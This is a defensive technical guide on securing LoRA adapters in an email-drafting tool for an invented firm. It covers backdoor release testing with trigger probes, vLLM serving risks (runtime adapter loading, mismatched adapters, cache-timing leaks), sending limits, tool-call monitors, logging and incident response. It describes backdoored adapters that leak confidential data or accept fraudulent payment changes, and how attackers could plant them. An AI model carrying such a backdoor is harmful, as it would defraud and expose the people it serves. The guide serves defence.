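Alder & Finch should test the complete drafting tool, with the same base model, prompt, adapter settings and tool descriptions that employees will use. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) found that adapters that are harmless alone can be harmful together, so the firm must test the exact combination of adapters it will deploy.

During the test, the tester replaces the function that sends email with a stand-in that records every tool call without sending anything. The tester also needs the model's full output, including any reasoning that the tool normally hides. In Kaplan's demonstration, the visible reply did not mention the email that leaked the data.

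All the names, prices and messages should be invented. A reasonable test might look like this:

| Part of the test | What the firm sends | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies | 300 typical messages | A wrong or missing answer, or a tool call that nobody requested |
| Confidential content | 100 threads with salaries, client prices or unpublished results | Confidential details in a message to someone who shouldn't have them |
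| Payment changes | 40 requests to change bank details, each with 25 different probes | A draft that accepts the change without promising to telephone |
| Named people | 10 requests, each with 30 different names | A different decision for one person without a good reason |
| Outside recipients | 100 tasks that involve sending or forwarding mail | An address that the user did not choose |
| Refusals | 100 improper requests, such as one for a colleague's home address | A draft that complies |

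This makes 1,900 drafts. The tester runs every message once with the adapter on and once with it off. If the model sends a client's prices to a stranger only when the adapter is on, the adapter is almost certainly the cause. If it does so in both runs, the adapter may not be the cause, but the tool still fails. The comparison also reveals safety alignment drift. If the base model declines 92 of the improper requests and the model with the adapter declines only 70, the firm should not release the adapter, even if there is no sign of a trigger.

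Some differences between the drafts are harmless, since the adapter is meant to change how they sound. A program can compare the tool calls, addresses and confidential details. A person then reads every payment-related draft that doesn't promise a phone call, and any other pair of drafts in which the decisions differ.

The confidential threads don't need special trigger phrases. Kaplan's adapter responded to confidential research data itself, so ordinary examples of the material the firm wants to protect have a fair chance of exposing that kind of backdoor. The examples should cover several subjects, because a backdoor might respond to drug research but not to salaries.

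The payment test uses Lelle's method. The 25 probes should include the firm's suppliers and projects, invoice references, and citations of rules or standards. Odd strings alone are not enough. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports that recent research on triggers has moved towards natural phrases that fit into legitimate messages.

Some probes should change the circumstances of a message instead of adding a phrase. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) used triggers based on the user's location and the language and formality of the request. The firm can send the same payment request in French, in very formal English, or with a different office in the user's profile. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a study of backdoors triggered by a particular speaker, mentions earlier work that spread the trigger over several parts of a conversation. The firm should therefore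 put a few requests at the end of a long thread, with names and references scattered through it.

Suppose one probe mentions "the Larkfield contract", and the adapter accepts 30 of the 40 changes. It wrongly accepts only one of the 40 with each of the other 24 probes. The mean attack rate is 5.4% and the outlier gap is nearly 70 points, so the firm should reject the adapter and investigate. If the tester had used another supplier's name instead of Larkfield, every probe might have scored 2.5%. The gap would then be zero, and the adapter would appear to make only occasional mistakes.

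The person writing the probes should ask the accounts office which names and references an outsider could plausibly use. The firm should keep the probes private and replace some of them for each test, because an attacker who knew them could choose a trigger they don't cover.

If the model's replies vary from run to run, the tester should repeat the most dangerous cases. A backdoor that works half the time on a given message would go undetected 50% of the time with one run, but only 12.5% of the time with three. The firm should treat a single unrequested email to an outside address as a failure of the whole test.

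### How much a pass establishes

As with the 100 planted phone numbers, finding no leaks in all 100 confidential threads suggests a leak rate below 3% for similar threads. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 0.3% for 1,000 payment drafts, but that is too optimistic because the drafts come from only 40 requests. More drafts from the same requests would not reveal a weakness that only other requests expose.

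These limits apply only to messages like those in the test, not to messages with a trigger that no probe resembled.

The higher the test's recall, the more a pass should reassure the firm. With the earlier figures of 1 bad adapter in 1,000, 85% recall and 1% false positives, a pass reduces the chance that an adapter is bad from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 6,600. If the attacker has chosen a trigger unlike any of the probes, recall could be close to zero, and a pass would barely change the chance. The firm can't tell which situation it is in.

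A pass also covers only the version the firm tested. A new base model, another adapter, a different value of α or an added tool could change the result, so the firm should repeat the test after any such change. The firm should add the test messages and the result to the adapter's provenance record. The entry should read "no failures in 1,900 drafts" rather than "no backdoor", because the test cannot rule out a backdoor.

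## Running adapters in a tool that can read and send messages

A release test covers one adapter, loaded in a known way. Once the tool is in service, the server may attach a different adapter to a user's request, an attacker may replace the tested adapter, or a message may contain a trigger that the test missed. Careful configuration makes the first two failures unlikely. The harm from a missed trigger depends on what the tool lets the model do.

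### One base model, many adapters

A server that merged every user's adapter would need a full copy of the model for each user. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, described a way to serve thousands of adapters from one copy. The server keeps the base model on the graphics processor and all the adapters in ordinary memory, and handles requests as follows:

1. Each request arrives with the name of an adapter.
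2. The server copies the adapters that the current requests need onto the graphics processor.
3. At each layer, it calculates Wx for all the requests together, because they share the base model's weights.
4. It calculates (α/r)BAx separately for each request, using that request's adapter, and adds the result.

Step 3 takes most of the work, so sharing it saves far more work than step 4 adds. Sheng and colleagues' system handled up to four times as much traffic as vLLM, a widely used serving program, did with the basic adapter support it had at the time.

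In this arrangement, one program handles requests from different people at the same time, and only a label connects each request to its adapter.

### Attaching the wrong adapter

In vLLM, a request names its adapter in the "model" field. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* guide doesn't describe any check that the sender is allowed to use that adapter, and vLLM includes adapters in its list of available models. The mail application must therefore choose the adapter from the user's login and ignore any adapter name that the user's browser or phone sends. Otherwise, Owen at Alder & Finch could change one word in a request and query Nadia's private adapter.

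A numbering mistake can have the same effect. Each adapter in vLLM also has an ID number, which must be unique, but vLLM does not enforce this. By default, it loads an adapter only if no adapter with the same ID is already in memory. If two offices numbered their adapters from 1, the server could answer the second office's requests with the first office's adapter and report no error.

The same default can keep an old adapter in service. If a nightly job writes new weights to the same folder and reuses the ID, the server may keep using yesterday's version. The simplest precaution is to give every version its own name and ID. Some systems, including Dynamo, the serving software described in NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, also cache the adapters they download, which adds another copy that could be out of date.

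The firm can check that each account uses its own adapter by setting up two test accounts whose adapters have learned different, unmistakable sign-offs. After each deployment, a script requests drafts from both accounts at once and checks that each draft has the right sign-off.

### Cached text from other people's requests

A server keeps a KV cache of intermediate results for the text it has processed. With prefix caching, it reuses these results when a later prompt begins with the same words. An adapter changes the results, so those from one adapter may be wrong for another. According to vLLM's *Prefix Caching*, the label on each cached block includes the adapter's ID. If a new version of an adapter keeps the old ID, the server could therefore also reuse results from the old weights, which is another reason to give each version a new ID.

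The cache can also reveal what other people have written. Replies start sooner when a prompt's opening is already cached, so an attacker can test a guessed opening by timing the reply. vLLM's *Security* guide cites research in which timing distinguished cached from uncached openings with an AUC of 0.99 for eight-token openings. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) also lists prompt leakage among the risks of shared caches.

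This attack would be difficult for an employee who can reach the server only through the mail tool, because the tool writes the start of every prompt. Someone who can send prompts directly to the server does not face this obstacle. vLLM's remedy is a "cache salt", a secret value added to each request so that only requests with the same salt share cached text. Per-user adapters with unique IDs already have separate caches, so the salt matters most for an organisation adapter. A different random salt for each employee gives the best protection, but the server must then process some shared text again.

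A firm that runs its adapters on a rented server also exposes them to the server's operator. In *Symbiosis* (2025), the firm runs the adapter on its own machine, which calls a shared base model over the network. The operator could still work out the adapter's weights from the numbers that pass between the two, so the firm adds noise to those numbers. The design in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* instead decrypts the adapter only inside a protected virtual machine. It doesn't try to prevent extraction through ordinary outputs.

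### Loading adapters while the server is running

vLLM can load an adapter at any time through a web request that gives a name and a file path. This function is off by default. It works only if the operator enables adapters and also sets VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING to true.

vLLM's current adapter guide permits runtime loading in production if the environment is isolated and fully trusted. Its security guide calls runtime loading "not a secure operation" and tells operators who need it to restrict it to trusted administrators. People often describe the setting as meant for local development, which is the slightly stricter wording of a warning in vLLM's code that Red Hat quotes.

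Red Hat shows an attack that uses three requests to load a malicious adapter, use it and unload it. Red Hat exaggerates when it says the attack leaves no lasting trace. The adapter has to be stored somewhere the server can read, which in Red Hat's example is the server's temporary folder, and a proxy in front of the server could log all three requests.

The malicious adapter in this sequence has its own name, so it affects only requests that use that name. To reach the firm's employees, an attacker would do better to replace the approved adapter. vLLM's "load_inplace" option allows this by loading new weights under an existing name.

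When a request names an unknown adapter, an optional vLLM plugin searches for it in a chosen folder or a list of Hugging Face repositories and loads what it finds. An ordinary request for a draft can therefore load an adapter. The vLLM project warns that the version that loads from Hugging Face is insecure and not intended for production.

An access key alone is not enough protection. The key the mail tool uses to request drafts also works for the loading function, so anyone who steals it can load an adapter if loading is enabled. vLLM also lists functions that need no key, including one that updates the model's weights. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw that let attackers use the server without the key from version 0.3.0 until it was fixed in 0.22.0. The operator should put the server on a private network, behind a proxy that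 forwards only requests for the drafting function.

Some products require the setting that allows adapters to be loaded at runtime. AIBrix, which manages groups of model servers, lists it as a prerequisite in its *Lora Dynamic Loading* guide, so a firm that uses AIBrix has to rely on isolating the server.

### Loading approved adapters at start-up

The safer method is to leave runtime loading off and name the approved adapters in the command that starts the server. An attacker then needs to change the command or the adapter files, which takes more access than sending a web request.

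Loading an adapter at start-up doesn't ensure that its files match an approved digest, and nothing in vLLM's guide suggests that the program checks this. An example in the guide names a Hugging Face repository without fixing a version. A comment in Red Hat's example calls the adapter "digest-pinned", but the setting contains an ordinary folder name with a version number. The operator therefore needs a short script that calculates the digests of the weights and configuration, compares them with the approved values, and starts the server only if they match.

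The drawback is that the firm must restart the server for every new adapter. It can avoid an interruption by starting a second server with the new adapter and moving requests to it. Switching an adapter off doesn't need a restart, because the mail application can name the base model in its requests instead of the adapter.

### What each limit on sending costs and misses

None of these measures stops an approved adapter that has a hidden backdoor. The firm can reduce the damage by restricting what happens to the model's output:

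| Limit | Cost to users | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The tool only writes drafts | Somebody has to send every message | Harmful wording that the user doesn't notice |
| The tool asks before it sends | An interruption, which people learn to click through | The same, and anything the confirmation screen leaves out |
| The tool can send only to permitted recipients | Extra steps for new contacts | An attacker who is already a permitted recipient |
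| The part that reads mail cannot send it | No single command to find a document and send it | Harmful text that the user passes from one part to the other |

A backdoor like the one in Kaplan's demonstration can't send mail from a draft-only tool, because the tool has no function for sending it. But a draft can leak data before anyone sends it. If the tool displays images from the web, the model can write an image address that contains a client's price, and the tool sends that price outside the firm when it fetches the image. The tool should therefore show drafts as plain text.

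Reviewing drafts is a weak defence against small changes. Suppose a customer asks Alder & Finch where to send a payment, and the draft gives an attacker's account number. The clerk reviewing it has seen hundreds of correct drafts and is unlikely to compare eight digits with the firm's records. Even if clerks caught nine out of ten wrong numbers, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of ten such drafts went out.

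Software can do this check better than a person. The model writes a placeholder where the bank details belong, and the tool fills it in from a record that the model can't change. The tool then blocks any draft that contains another account number. The tool could also add the promise to telephone about changed details, as fixed text in every reply on that subject. These measures don't help with harmful wording that nobody anticipated, such as a friendly agreement to a worse price.

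A confirmation screen is useful only if it shows the exact message the software will send, with every recipient and attachment. A summary written by the model could leave out the part that matters. Asking for confirmation less often also helps people pay attention, so the firm might ask only about new recipients, attachments and payments.

The mail server or another program outside the model has to enforce recipient restrictions, because a backdoored model can ignore any rule in its prompt. A simple rule is that the tool may reply only to people already in the conversation, which would have blocked the outside address in Kaplan's demonstration. An attacker can get around this rule by writing to the firm and copying in a second address, so the user should have to approve any address that an outsider adds. The rule must also cover blind copies, calendar invitations and automatic forwarding.

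The last limit splits the tool into a part that reads the mailbox and writes drafts, and a part that can send messages but receives only text the user has approved. The firm can also restrict what the first part reads. If the model can read only the current supplier's messages when it answers that supplier, a backdoor can't put another client's contract into the reply. The drafts will sometimes be worse, because the model can't look up useful background.

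For Alder & Finch, a draft-only tool that fills in bank details from the firm's records is the best starting point. It requires one click per message, and employees already approve every message.

### Comparing what the user asked with what the tool did

If a tool can send messages, the firm can monitor its tool calls. Kaplan argues that the firm should look for actions that don't match the user's request, since a backdoor has to act to do harm. If the user asks the tool to "email Priya about moving the meeting", it should send one message, to Priya. Any message sent in response to "help me write this section" would be a mismatch.

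A monitor can turn each request into a short list of permitted actions, recipients and attachments, then check every tool call against that list before the software runs it. It should build the list only from what the user typed. If it also used incoming mail, an attacker could send a message that gets a harmful action onto the list.

The method is weakest when the request is vague. "Sort this out with Pellworth" might permit one email or five. The method also misses harmful content in a message the user requested. If a clerk asks the tool to answer a supplier and the reply accepts new bank details, the tool call still matches the request.

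The best-known claims for monitoring come from companies that sell it. Kaplan's article doesn't report how often Origin's software raises false alarms or misses attacks, and Red Hat's demonstration used only four prompts.

Red Hat also says its own security product will raise an alert before the first malicious request finishes, but it presents this as a product feature, not a test result. The product looks for unexpected programs calling the model server, so an approved adapter that misused the ordinary mail function would not trigger an alert.

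A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of Alder & Finch's 10,000 daily requests would produce 100 false alerts a day. If it checked only the 300 requests that led to a tool call, the same error rate would produce three, which one person could investigate properly.

A firm should measure the error rates itself before it lets a monitor block anything. It can run the monitor silently for two weeks and have the employees involved label each alert. To estimate how many attacks the monitor misses, a tester can add 100 unrequested tool calls to invented tasks. This estimate will apply only to the kinds of attack the tester thought of.

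### What to log without copying mail

An investigator needs to know which adapter produced a message and what the tool did with it, but rarely needs another copy of the text. For each request, the log can hold:

- the time, the user's internal number and the message's identifier in the mail system;
- the digests of the adapter and the base model;
- the name of each tool call, the number of attachments and the monitor's decision;
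- a keyed digest of each recipient's address;
- whether the user edited the draft before sending it.

An ordinary digest would not hide an email address, because anyone can compute the digests of likely addresses and look for a match. A keyed digest also depends on a secret key, which the firm should store separately from the log.

An authorised investigator can use the message identifier to find the text in the mailbox, where the usual permissions still apply. This fails if somebody has deleted the message, so the firm may want its mail system to keep deleted messages for a month. Recording every prompt in full, as Origin's software does, makes investigation easier but creates a second archive of private mail. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text only for requests that the monitor flags, encrypt it and delete it after the investigation.

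### Responding to a suspected adapter

Suppose a supplier telephones Alder & Finch on 20 June to ask why the firm agreed by email to pay a new account. The adapter has been in use since 1 June. The firm should respond in this order:

1. **Disable the adapter.** The operator blocks requests for it at the proxy and suspends any function that sends mail. The server should keep running, because restarting it would erase the copy in memory, which may be the only evidence if an attacker loaded something at runtime.
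2. **Fall back to the base model.** The mail application names the base model in its requests and uses written style descriptions. The operator should start this on a clean server, since an attacker may have changed more than the adapter.
3. **Preserve the file and the logs.** Someone copies the adapter's weights and configuration, the contents of the server's memory and the logs to storage that nobody can alter. The copies need the same access limits as the firm's mail.
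4. **Find the affected messages.** The log lists every message that the adapter helped to write. If the twelve people in the accounts office each asked for 20 drafts on 15 working days, there are 3,600 drafts. If 2% mention bank details, staff should read those 72 first, then telephone the recipients and stop any payments.
5. **Trace the training data.** The dataset record shows which replies the firm used and who wrote them. If the adapter came from another company, the firm sends that company the digest.
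6. **Retrain and retest.** The new adapter starts from the untouched base model, without the bad examples and without any replies that the suspected adapter drafted. The phrase that set off the backdoor becomes a new probe in the release test.

Under the EU's data protection regulation, the firm normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator after it learns that personal data reached the wrong people. It therefore can't wait until the technical investigation is over to find the affected messages.

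The firm should rehearse its fallback before anything goes wrong. A base model may behave badly without its adapter. Apple's compressed model, for example, needs an adapter to restore its accuracy. In such cases, the firm should fall back to an earlier approved adapter or switch the feature off.

### Retesting after a base-model update

A new base model needs a newly trained adapter and the full release test. The serving software may not catch a mismatch between the adapter and the base model. In vLLM, the operator can record the base model's name next to each adapter, but according to vLLM this is mainly for display.

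Changing a server setting can also alter an adapter's effect. One vLLM option restricts adapters to certain layers of the model, so part of a tested adapter might no longer apply. Another option, for "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token, requires the operator to state how each adapter arranges its weights. If the operator gets this wrong, vLLM can load the weights into the wrong places and produce nonsense without reporting an error.

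Before switching to the new base model and adapter, the firm should run the same invented messages through the old and new pairs and read the drafts that differ in substance. It should keep both parts of the old pair for a few weeks, because restoring only the old adapter would recreate the mismatch.

### A vendor's feature adapter on a phone

Suppose a vendor ships a mail-summarising adapter to 10 million phones. Summarising doesn't require sending mail or using the web, so the vendor should give the model no tools. A backdoor in the adapter could then change only what the user reads. That could still do harm, for example if a summary presented a fraudulent message as a genuine warning from the user's bank.

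Attackers may also tamper with the app itself. OWASP describes attackers who take an app apart, replace its model and persuade people to install the altered copy, and says that an attack of this kind on older predictive models affected 116 apps on Google Play. The minimum controls are:

- The vendor signs the adapter, and the app checks its digest and the base model's version before loading it.
- The app encrypts the adapter and uses the phone maker's attestation service, which helps the vendor's servers to recognise altered copies of the app.
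- The model has no tools, and each summary appears beside the real sender's address and a link to the full message.
- The vendor sends each new adapter to 1% of phones first.
- The vendor can switch the adapter off remotely, after which the app shows the first lines of each message.

The first 1% of users would still be 100,000 people, so a gradual release can't replace the release test. The vendor also can't read its users' mail to look for bad summaries, so it will depend on users to report them. Offline phones will keep using a bad adapter until they reconnect.

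### An organisation adapter on a server

Alder & Finch runs one adapter for replies to suppliers, on its own server, and retrains it every month. It needs these controls:

- A script checks the digests and loads the adapter at start-up from storage that the server can't change. Runtime loading stays off.
- The server runs vLLM 0.22.0 or later on a private network, behind a proxy that forwards only the drafting function.
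- Each employee's requests carry a separate cache salt.
- The tool only writes drafts, and software outside the model fills in the bank details.
- The log records the adapter's digest for every draft, and the operator practises the switch to the base model twice a year.

This tool doesn't need a monitor for tool calls because the model can't make any. If the firm later allows automatic sending, it should add recipient restrictions and a monitor at the same time.

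### Private adapters retrained every night

A service that retrains 500 private adapters each night is much harder to protect, because nobody can test them by hand before morning. At Chakravorty's rate, it would also need 38 machines like his to finish the training within eight hours.

Nightly training also conflicts with the month's wait before using new mail. The service can keep the wait by training each night on mail that is at least a month old, but each new adapter then differs from the last by one day of old messages. Monthly training would give almost the same drafts with about a thirtieth of the work. A firm that insists on nightly training should have at least these controls:

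- A separate process trains each adapter from the untouched base model and can read only that user's mail.
- The service encrypts each adapter with its owner's key and gives every version a new name and ID.
- The mail application chooses the adapter from the user's login, and the two test accounts check the matching every night.
- A program runs 50 fixed test messages through each adapter, looking for wrong payment replies, private details and unrequested tool calls.
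- The tool only writes drafts.

The nightly schedule makes runtime loading unnecessary. Once training ends, the service can start a new server with the night's approved adapters and move users to it.

The tests produce 25,000 drafts a night, so a program has to judge almost all of them. It should compare each adapter's results with a fixed reference as well as with the previous night's, because an attacker who added one poisoned reply a day might never cause a large change overnight. An employee whose adapter fails a check keeps the previous version until someone has reviewed the failure. If the checks wrongly rejected 1% of clean adapters, about five employees a night would be kept on the previous version, and most of them would not notice a difference.
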